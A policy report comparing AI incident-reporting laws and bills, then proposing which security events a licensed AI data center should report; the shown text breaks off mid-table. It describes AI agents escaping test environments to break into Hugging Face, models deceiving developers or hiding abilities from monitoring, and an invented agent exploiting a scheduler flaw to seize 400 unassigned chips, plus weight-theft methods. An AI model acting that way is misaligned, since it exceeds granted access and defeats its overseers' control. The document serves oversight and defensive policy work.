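California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar commitment. Under the California and New York laws, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it causes death or injury. The EU code does not have this condition, and neither does the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. All of these measures apply to companies that develop models, so a company that only runs the data center has no duty to report under any of them.

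### California's injury condition

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A 10-megawatt facility with 8,000 H100 chips would need about a year to do that much computing, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

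These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text of the law, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, lists four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law defines such a risk by reference to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
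- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

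The injury condition makes the first item nearly useless against theft. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model has no reason to injure anyone soon afterward, and the developer may never learn that a stolen copy later helped someone build a weapon. By the time an injury made the theft reportable, officials would have lost their best chance to trace the copy.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but the state may never learn that those protections failed. A developer that promised in the published document to report thefts would have to do so, because breaking the document's commitments is also a violation.

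The list also helps explain why a California official thought the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Nobody was hurt, and only the fourth kind of incident requires neither an injury nor a disaster. That kind involves a model that deceives its own developer, not one that breaks into another company's servers.

California's emergency services office, Cal OES, has a page titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* that links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the names removed.

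Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. They apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup that trained a huge model on investors' money would have the same duty to report but would face no penalty under that section for failing to do so.

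### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's text of the law, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, including the condition that incidents involving model weights must result in injury, but allows only 72 hours to report them. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

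The 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. A slow developer could argue that it met the deadline by reporting within 72 hours of its formal determination, even if it had suspected the incident for weeks. Deleting the first option would fix this.

New York also comes close to licensing developers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the developer's owners, three contacts and its New York offices, but the statute does not include data center locations among the required contents.

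Illinois followed on July 7, 2026, with a law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the deadline is the same 72 hours but runs only from reasonable belief, and that reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the law as covering "certain" unauthorized access to weights, so it probably has a condition like California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

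California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict as the state's own and is meant to address catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably would not qualify, because it covers cyberattacks in general. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report when they file it.

### Europe's five days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay", which developers accept by signing the code. Developers report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national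 authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Copying model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured, whether a thief copies them or the model copies itself.

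The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. That wording suits harm caused by a model better than theft of the model, and five days is a long time to wait while a theft is in progress. A cloud provider covered by NIS2 would have to send its early warning about the same break-in four days sooner.

After the first report, a developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must watch outside sources such as news reports and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. A data center operator could use that channel to tell a developer about a suspicious login, but the code doesn't require it to.

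act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes two other features of the Commission's approach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. Developers should also keep records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence of what led to an incident tends to be scattered and soon overwritten. The second point matters a great deal for theft. If the network logs last 30 days and the theft comes to light after nineteen months, as at Google, even a punctual report will be nearly empty.

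Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer may show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would do more than any other bill in Congress to alert a government quickly to stolen weights. It uses California's four kinds of incident but removes the injury conditions. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, any change to them, any exfiltration of them and any loss of control of a model would count as an incident.

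The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovery. Ordinary reports would go through a confidential channel to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and anything else the Under Secretary required by regulation.

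"Any" access is a strict test. An engineer who only opened a weights file without permission would trigger a federal report. That seems tolerable, since such files should have few authorized users and good logs. The bill leaves unclear whether the theft of encrypted weights without the key must be reported. Ordinary account theft would stay outside the first category, because a criminal with a customer's stolen password can use a model without accessing its weights.

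The bill does not define "loss of control". An agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company has plausibly escaped its developer's control, so the Hugging Face case would probably have counted. OpenAI publicly identified its models' involvement on July 21, so its report would have been due no later than July 24. If it had enough facts on July 5, when staff found the takeover of its package server, the report would have been due on July 8, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

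State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and could sue if the federal government had not already done so. Small and large frontier developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that hid a theft for a year could owe up to $365 million. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual summary with the names removed.

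Confidentiality is the weakest part of the bill's drafting. Officials would have to restrict access to people who need to know, but the bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only the assessments that outside verifiers write about the largest developers. Incident reports would be protected only by the general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Each state that opted in would also hold copies subject to its own records law. Congress should add a sentence extending the bill's exemption to incident reports.

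The bill would also stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The ban would complicate state licensing of compute facilities. A state could probably still require a company that only provides cloud services to report a break-in, because the ban protects only companies that build, train or own models. A developer that ran its own facility could argue that the ban protected it whenever a break-in involved a model.

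None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill's referral to two committees on July 23. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Two other House bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Its main purpose is to make large developers keep the ability to shut their models down, and incident reporting is a smaller part. A developer would have 15 days from becoming aware of an incident to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. Under the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the incidents that count are:

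- interference with an instruction to shut a model down
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights

A human thief who copied the weights would not trigger any of these. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI break-in, which the sponsors cited as a reason for the bill, might therefore not qualify, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). The drafters had not anticipated the attack. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach,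 AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). A regulator could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion for other structured testing has no such limit, and Congress would do better to end the whole exclusion once a test affects an outsider.

The Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. At $2 an hour for an H100 and the same 40 percent efficiency as before, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The bill might therefore cover some models that fall just short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. That sum will buy more operations as computing gets cheaper, but the department would have to update the definitions every year.

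Moran also has a bill devoted to reporting, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A June draft would give developers seven days to report an incident after they know or reasonably believe it has happened. It goes further on theft than any of the others because it would cover attempted weight theft that had a credible prospect of success. It would also cover near misses in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. This near-miss rule wouldn't apply if the developer's own safeguards worked.

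The Secretary of Commerce would choose which models to cover, based on their capabilities or other criteria, so the bill doesn't need a fixed threshold for the number of operations. Reports would be exempt from public records laws. Governments could use them to respond to a danger, but not to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case over the incident. These protections would encourage frank reports, but the limits on use would hinder a licensing regulator. If a report revealed that an operator had left a door unlocked for a year, the regulator would have to prove it from other evidence before tightening the license.

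### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include reporting breaches to the government, and auditors could check whether companies did. But none of these steps legally requires companies to report a breach by a deadline.

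### What chip-export rules ask

The US Commerce Department approves individual data centers, but only foreign ones, through its Data Center Validated End User program, created in 2024. An approved facility can receive advanced American chips without a separate export license for each shipment. Applicants have to describe their physical security, cybersecurity and customers, and accept visits by US officials. Approved facilities must also keep records and report to the department. Because the department can revoke its approval, the program is the closest thing the US has to a facility license.

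The program exists to keep chips away from the wrong users, and its reporting requirements serve that purpose. It does not appear to set a deadline for reporting stolen weights or a break-in that left the chips in place. The Biden administration reworked the program in January 2025 as part of a broader rule on AI exports, and the Trump administration said that May it would rescind that rule. Outside the program, US export law mostly encourages companies to disclose their own violations rather than requiring it.

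The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they got credible information that a covered chip was somewhere other than the approved location, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering. Covered chips would also need a way to verify their location before they could be exported.

An inspector can detect diverted chips by counting the ones that remain, but copying model weights removes no chips. A facility could therefore account for every chip and pass every export check even though an intruder had copied its models.

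### Models below the threshold

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act target developers of very large models, and California, New York and the federal bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Someone could therefore steal one of the world's best models without triggering the FRONTIER Act's duty to report.

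The problem will probably get worse, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such gains when reviewing the threshold every two years, but allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. That looks like a mistake, since more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. California handles this better by having its technology department recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would still have to act on them.

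Europe's presumption applies at a lower threshold, so it would cover many models that the American rules miss. A facility license could avoid the question of which models are covered by basing the duty to report on the facility's size. Nobody would then need to work out how a stolen model was trained before deciding whether its theft had to be reported.

### When the data center knows first

Suppose a cloud provider finds on March 1 that an intruder has copied a tenant's storage, including the weights of a frontier model. The provider's lawyers spend two weeks deciding what the contract allows it to say, and it tells the tenant on March 15. Under the FRONTIER Act, the tenant's 72-hour reporting deadline would run from March 15, so a report on March 18 would be on time. The government would learn of the breach 17 days after the provider did, and neither company would have broken the Act. The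 provider could have reported the breach itself through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to members of the public, but it would have had no duty to do so.

The AI-specific rules also leave out most physical attacks on a facility. Entry with a forged badge, a drone strike or sabotaged cooling is not by itself an incident under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, even if thousands of chips stop working. The provider might have to report some of these events under NIS2 or, eventually, CIRCIA, but officials would not learn from those reports which model was inside. Only the tenant could tell them, and its reporting duty covers only the model, not the facility.

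The table compares the main instruments as of early December 2026. Illinois is missing because its deadlines match New York's.

| Instrument and status | Who reports | Do stolen weights count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10^26 operations | No | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from state records law |
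| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations | No | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Department of Financial Services | Exempt from state records law |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Developers that sign it | Yes, if the breach is serious | 5 days from awareness | AI Office | EU confidentiality rules |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Developers above 10^26 operations | Yes | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Commerce Department; states that opt in | Restricted access, but no explicit records exemption |
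| AI Kill Switch Act, pending | Developers with $500 million in revenue from a covered system | Not if a person stole them | 15 days from awareness | Department of Homeland Security | Exempt from federal and state records laws |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Developers that Commerce designates | Yes, and so do credible attempts | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | Commerce Department | Exempt from records laws, with limits on use against the developer |
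| Data Center Validated End User program | Approved foreign data centers | No apparent duty | Periodic reports | Commerce Department | Export-control confidentiality |
| Chip Security Act, proposed | Chip exporters | No; it concerns chips | Promptly | Commerce Department | Probably the same |

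## Which events should a licensed facility have to report?

No existing rule fits a data center that holds other companies' AI models, so a license would need its own list of reportable events. The best general test is probably whether someone or something got past a protection, even if nobody has found any harm yet. The list would also need a few additions, above all large data transfers that the operator can't explain. Most failed attempts and small weaknesses could go in an internal log that inspectors can read.

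### Six events at an invented facility

Suppose a publicly traded cloud company operates a 50-megawatt data center. Its main tenant, a private AI developer, stores the weights of a frontier model there. Six things happen in one year:

1. A drone hovers over the cooling equipment for 20 minutes and leaves.
2. Entry records show a guard's badge opening a server hall while the guard was at home. Someone had cloned the badge. Nothing seems to be missing.
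3. Technicians unpack new servers and find that someone has altered their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a machine. They don't install the servers.
4. About a terabyte of encrypted data leaves the storage network over a weekend. Staff can't explain it, because some of the logs are missing.
5. A hacker uses a stolen maintenance password to change the cooling settings, and half the chips shut down for nine hours.
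6. The developer's AI agent, which has permission to use 64 chips, exploits a flaw in the scheduling software to run on 400 more. The extra chips were idle, so no other customer notices.

A terabyte is enough to hold a frontier model, so a transfer of that size over a weekend might be the theft of a model or just a misconfigured backup.

### What attackers go after

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, in nine categories. The methods range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials.

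Some attacks don't require a break-in. For example, an attacker can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. This would look much like ordinary customer traffic to the operator, so a facility license should probably leave reporting it to the developer.

A later RAND report identifies 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights, the ideas and techniques behind a model. RAND considers these insights harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across an organization. Many never need to enter a data center, so most thefts of insights would not appear in a facility's reports.

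RAND's 2024 list also covers only the theft of model weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or stop it from running. A regulator who relied on it alone would overlook the sabotaged cooling and the agent.

Equipment can arrive already compromised, as the altered servers did. The American Security Project warns that power, cooling and building controls come from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. US companies also regularly buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling technology from China.

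Staff may be the biggest risk. RAND's experts disagreed about many advanced attacks but generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as outsider breaches, and notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to AI data centers. Outsiders can also take over an employee's equipment. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

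Attacks on buildings, power and cooling don't have to involve data. According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as generators. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation. Similar controllers are common in the kinds of municipal water systems that supply data centers.

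Finally, someone might use the chips without permission. A criminal could mine cryptocurrency, a banned customer could train a model, and an AI agent could take more chips than its owner assigned. Attackers could also use the machines to disrupt the power grid. The American Security Project describes how they could switch a large facility's workload on and off, changing its power demand by more than 100 megawatts and perhaps causing failures elsewhere.

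### Four places to set the threshold

A license could require a facility to report actual harm, defeated protections, attempted breaches or newly discovered weaknesses. A vague threshold is hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) as a warning because, four years after it passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

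The proposed CIRCIA rule would require reports only of incidents that cause actual harm. This keeps the number of reports down, and each report concerns something that plainly went wrong. CISA reduces the risk of missing quiet intrusions by treating some access as harmful in itself. An outsider's persistent access would typically count, and even brief access to the most powerful accounts might.

A harm threshold can still miss stolen weights, as California's injury condition shows. It also misses useful warnings. For example, CISA says companies probably wouldn't have to report an attack that exploits a known flaw if staff quickly detect and stop it, but other operators with the same flaw would want to know about it.

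It is usually better to require a report when someone defeats a protection than to wait for evidence of harm. Staff can often tell that an intruder opened a door long before they know what the intruder did inside. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm.

The test needs a limit, or facilities would have to report every infected office laptop. When RAND scored attacks, it counted one as successful only if the attack directly helped the attacker reach the model weights, even if further steps remained. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. A license could use the same limit and extend it to the systems that keep the machines running.

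The main weakness of this test is trusted insiders. An engineer who copies a model using valid access may not defeat any protection, so a license should also treat the use of valid access for an unapproved purpose as a breach. Breach counts could also mislead, since a facility with five layers of defense has more protections to defeat than one with two and may report more breaches despite being safer.

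Requiring facilities to report attempted intrusions works better for physical security than for networks. Few people try to break into a data center, so an attempt is informative, and the police may still catch the intruder. Most internet-connected networks, however, constantly receive automated scans and password guesses. The NRC counts attempted intrusions and CISA wouldn't, and each approach suits what the agency regulates. But some network attempts deserve different treatment from others. For example, a phishing email aimed at the three people who can approve a copy of the weights should be treated differently from one sent to every employee.

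The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that attempt to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, according to PYMNTS. A single serious attempt could be a valuable warning, but a facility that runs thousands of AI agents might see many trivial ones, such as an agent trying to open a folder it has no permission to read.

Reports of weaknesses come earliest, sometimes before any attacker has noticed them. But every large facility has weaknesses, and an operator that must report all of them has a reason not to look for them. The NRC's physical security rules (eCFR) avoid this by covering only new weaknesses that could defeat a plant's defense plan. For an AI facility, the equivalent might be a flaw that by itself would let one person copy a model or shut down the site.

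### How existing rules would treat the six events

The table shows how each rule would apply if it covered this facility, CISA's final rule kept the proposed test, and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The operator would report under the first three sets of rules, and the developer under the FRONTIER Act.

| Event | NRC rules | CIRCIA, as proposed | SEC Item 1.05 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
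| Drone overhead | Yes, as suspicious activity | No | No | No |
| Cloned badge | Yes, as unauthorized entry | Probably not | No | No |
| Altered firmware | Probably, as a cyberattack that could have done harm | No | No | No |
| Unexplained traffic | Perhaps, as a sign of intelligence gathering | Only if the operator reasonably believes that someone took important data | Only if the operator finds that a material theft occurred | Only if the developer reasonably believes that someone accessed or took the weights |
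| Sabotaged cooling | Yes, as tampering that interrupted operations | Yes | Only if material | No |
| Agent on unassigned chips | Probably only in the internal log | Only if it gained powerful access | No | Perhaps, as "loss of control" |

The nuclear rules cover the most events, three clearly and a fourth probably. CIRCIA clearly covers only the sabotaged cooling, and neither the SEC's rule nor the FRONTIER Act clearly covers any of the events. The SEC's rule exists to inform investors, so this is not really a fault in it. More worryingly, none of the four clearly covers the unexplained traffic or the agent, the two events most specific to AI.

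Outbound traffic is hard to classify because the operator may know that a terabyte left the facility, but perhaps only the developer could tell whether it was the model. Under CISA's test, the operator would have to report only if it reasonably believed that a substantial loss had occurred. Poor logs make that belief harder to form, so an operator with poor logs might not have to report a loss that an operator with better logs would.

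Under CISA's proposed rule for CIRCIA, the operator would not have to tell the government that somebody had altered the servers' firmware. The rule requires actual harm, such as unauthorized access to a company's systems or data, and the technicians prevented that by checking the servers first. This omission is strange because CISA names the tampered SolarWinds updates as one of the main reasons Congress passed the law.

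The NRC's cyber rule, also in eCFR, would probably cover the firmware because it requires reports of attacks that could have done harm. The agency has proposed dropping that requirement, and if it does, the rule would no longer cover the firmware.

Whether the agent incident must be reported depends on details that a busy operator might not investigate. If the flaw gave the agent administrator rights over the scheduling system, CISA might treat the access as a substantial loss of confidentiality. If the agent only ran programs on idle chips, there was probably no serious disruption to report. Because the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", the developer could argue that an agent it could switch off at any time was still under control.

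### What it would cost to report everything

To close these gaps, a regulator might ask facilities to report every alert that staff investigate. As an invented example, suppose ten licensed facilities each investigate 200 alerts a month, and one alert in 500 is a real breach. The regulator would receive 10 × 200 × 12 = 24,000 reports a year, 48 of them about real breaches.

Reading 24,000 reports a year would be affordable. At half an hour each, they would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time analysts. But if each report cost $1,000 to prepare and check, operators would spend $24 million a year, or $500,000 for every real breach.

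The larger problem is telling the breaches from the false alarms. Suppose the analysts recognize 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other reports. They would flag about 43 breaches and 1,198 false alarms, so about one flagged report in 29 would be real. The analysts would need to look more closely at each one, probably by calling an operator whose staff had already investigated it.

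At this hypothetical rate, ten AI facilities would produce 200,000 reports in a little over eight years, about as many as CISA expected from all 16 critical infrastructure sectors through 2033.

A very high threshold would also be a mistake. If only 12 of the 48 breaches did visible harm, a rule that required reporting only for visible harm would leave the regulator unaware of the other 36.

The operator's own staff can do much of the sorting. Suppose they find an innocent explanation for 95 percent of alerts and report the rest. The regulator would get 1,200 reports, and one in 25 would involve a real breach if staff never dismissed one. That assumption is optimistic, given that OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026. Inspectors should therefore read the reports and also check a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

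### Suspicious activity and near misses

Licensed facilities should generally have to report suspicious physical activity. Police can question a stranger outside the fence only if somebody calls while the stranger is there. One operator also can't know that the same drone flew over two other facilities that week. The nuclear rules exclude routine aircraft flights and activity that appears innocent, and a data center near an airport would need both exceptions.

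Facilities should log most suspicious digital activity rather than report it, because there is so much of it. The exceptions they report should include approaches to staff and contractors as well as digital activity. A stranger who offers an engineer money for access, or asks a contractor how the facility protects its weights, has shown interest in a particular target. RAND lists bribery and extortion as methods of theft, and network logs won't record either.

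Near misses are harder to classify. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt those that the developer's own safeguards stopped. This makes sense for a single company, since a safeguard that works needs no repair, but it would exempt the altered firmware, which the technicians caught through a deliberate check that other customers of the same supplier may not have made. An operator should therefore report a near miss to the regulator if the same attack could easily succeed elsewhere, even if the operator handled it perfectly.

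Logs have a security advantage over a central database, because a spy who steals one log learns only one facility's weaknesses. The nuclear rules also let operators record security problems in the system they use to track other repairs and restrict who sees the sensitive parts. Operators may therefore not need a separate log, which staff might forget to fill in.

Nuclear plants must log much the same facts that they put in their written reports. The operator of an AI facility should keep similarly detailed logs, and should also record who decided that an alert was harmless and why. An inspector could then identify who dismissed a real breach, and the operator would have evidence of good faith if the explanation was wrong but reasonable.

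Operators could send the regulator counts of security events by category every few months, without describing any particular weakness. The counts could reveal patterns that don't appear in any single log. If six facilities each reported a sudden rise in tampered deliveries, the regulator could ask for the details.

Operators sometimes create a gap in security themselves. Nuclear plants must report when they suspend security measures, even if nobody takes advantage of it. A data center might switch off outbound traffic monitoring during an upgrade. The operator could log a short, planned interruption with a substitute in place, but should report an unplanned loss of monitoring around the model weights to the regulator, because a theft during that time might leave no trace.

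### An illustrative list

The NRC sorts its reportable events into hostile actions, significant security events, security challenges and failures of the security program. The list below follows that graded approach. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any law, bill or agency proposal.

| Grade | What belongs in it | From the example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An attack in progress or a credible warning of one; sabotage that stops much of the facility; good reason to believe that someone has copied or altered model weights without permission; an attack from the facility on outside systems | Sabotaged cooling |
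| Breach | Anyone or anything getting past a protection around the weights, the server halls or the systems that control the machines; use of valid access for an unapproved purpose; a large outbound transfer that staff can't explain | Cloned badge, unexplained traffic, agent |
| Serious warning | Tampered equipment or software; a newly found flaw that alone would let one person copy a model or stop the facility; loss of monitoring around the weights; an attempt to recruit or coerce staff; physical surveillance or attempted entry | Altered firmware, drone |
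| Internal log | Blocked digital attacks, small weaknesses, explained alerts and planned interruptions with a substitute in place | None of the six |

An event could move between grades as staff learned more. If staff found the missing logs and they showed that the terabyte was the developer's model, the operator would treat the event as an emergency. If the terabyte was a backup, the operator would retract the report. If a thief had taken an encrypted copy, the event could remain graded as a breach, as long as somebody had confirmed that the key was safe.

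The rule on unexplained transfers matters most, because the operator would have to report any large transfer for which it lacked an innocent explanation, even without evidence of theft. The license would need to define "large", perhaps as half the size of the smallest protected model stored at the site. Staff would also need to add up transfers to related destinations over time. Otherwise a thief could stay below the limit by sending a thousand one-gigabyte files. The regulator could keep the exact figure secret.

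An important training technique might fit in a short email, so its theft would not trigger this rule or any other based on data volume. The developer would have to detect the theft by monitoring who opens its documents, wherever it stores them.

The words "anyone or anything" cover the agent, so an operator wouldn't have to decide whether software can have bad intentions or whether its owner had lost control of it. The agent got past a limit on its access, so the event is a breach. If the scheduler had assigned the extra chips by mistake, the agent wouldn't have got past any limit, and the mistake would go in the log. If the same flaw let hundreds of agents do the same thing, one report with a count would be more useful than hundreds of separate reports.

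Physical and digital events should stay on one list. Staff might neglect a separate cyber list, as nuclear operators did with their cyber rule. A digital attack might also begin with a cloned badge, and a guard and a network engineer may each see only part of it.

The operator would also need reports from its tenants, since a tenant might be the first to notice that its agent had exceeded its limits or that someone had altered its model. The license should treat a tenant's refusal to help identify an unexplained transfer as a reason to report the transfer.

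## How fast should the report go, and to whom?

Existing rules give companies between 15 minutes and 15 days to report a security incident. A short deadline doesn't guarantee an early report, because the countdown starts much later under some rules than under others. For the worst events at an AI facility, the best rule would probably require a phone call within an hour of discovery and a fuller report a few days later. Even a call that fast would rarely stop a theft of model weights. It would mostly help officials trace the stolen copy and protect other facilities.

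### Deadlines from 15 minutes to 15 days

The table shows when the first report is due under each set of rules. CIRCIA's rule is still pending, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU code of practice is voluntary.

| Deadline | Who reports | Clock trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | US nuclear plants under attack | Discovery | NRC |
| 1 hour | US electric utilities, for emergencies | The incident itself | Department of Energy |
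| 1 hour | Critical infrastructure operators in China | Detection | The competent authority |
| 4 hours | Other network operators in China | Detection | The competent authority |
| 6 hours | Companies in India, including data centers | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | CERT-In |
| 24 hours | EU data centers and cloud providers (NIS2) | Reasonable certainty | National authority or response team |
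| 36 hours | US banks | The bank's own determination | Main federal bank regulator |
| 72 hours | US defense contractors | Discovery | Department of Defense |
| 72 hours | US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Reasonable belief | CISA |
| 72 hours | AI developers, New York | Determination or reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services |
| 4 business days | US listed companies | A finding that the incident is material | The public |
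| 5 days | AI developers, EU code, for stolen weights | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office |
| 15 days | AI developers, California | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

Electric utilities are unusual because their deadline runs from the incident itself. The Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* is due within one hour of an emergency, or six hours of a less urgent event. Under the 2018 version of the form, utilities had one hour to report cyber events that interrupted the electrical system.

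*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a joint rule from three federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), covers incidents that have seriously disrupted a bank's business or are reasonably likely to. A theft that disrupted nothing might not meet that test. The Defense Department's contract clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), is broader and includes incidents with a "potentially adverse effect" on sensitive military information or the systems that hold it.

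India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, set its six-hour deadline in April 2022. China's newest measures took effect on November 1, 2025. ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025) gives the one-hour and four-hour deadlines, and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the main duties to older Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), the measures require foreign and domestic network operators in China to report only incidents above a threshold, such as the exposure of more than a million citizens' personal information. A theft of model weights would probably have to qualify under a different criterion.

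Seventy-two hours has become roughly the standard US reporting deadline. A rule proposed in June 2026 would extend it to most federal contractors that handle sensitive government information, replacing the eight hours in an earlier draft. An industry source quoted in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) called the number "largely a policy decision" and not the result of any study. The Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days, but there seems to be little evidence for either figure.

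### When the clock starts

Suppose an intruder starts copying a frontier model from a data center at 9 a.m. on Monday, April 5. Two weeks later, an engineer notices a large unexplained transfer. The next table assumes, unrealistically, that every rule in it covers this theft.

| Clock trigger | When it happens | Rule | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
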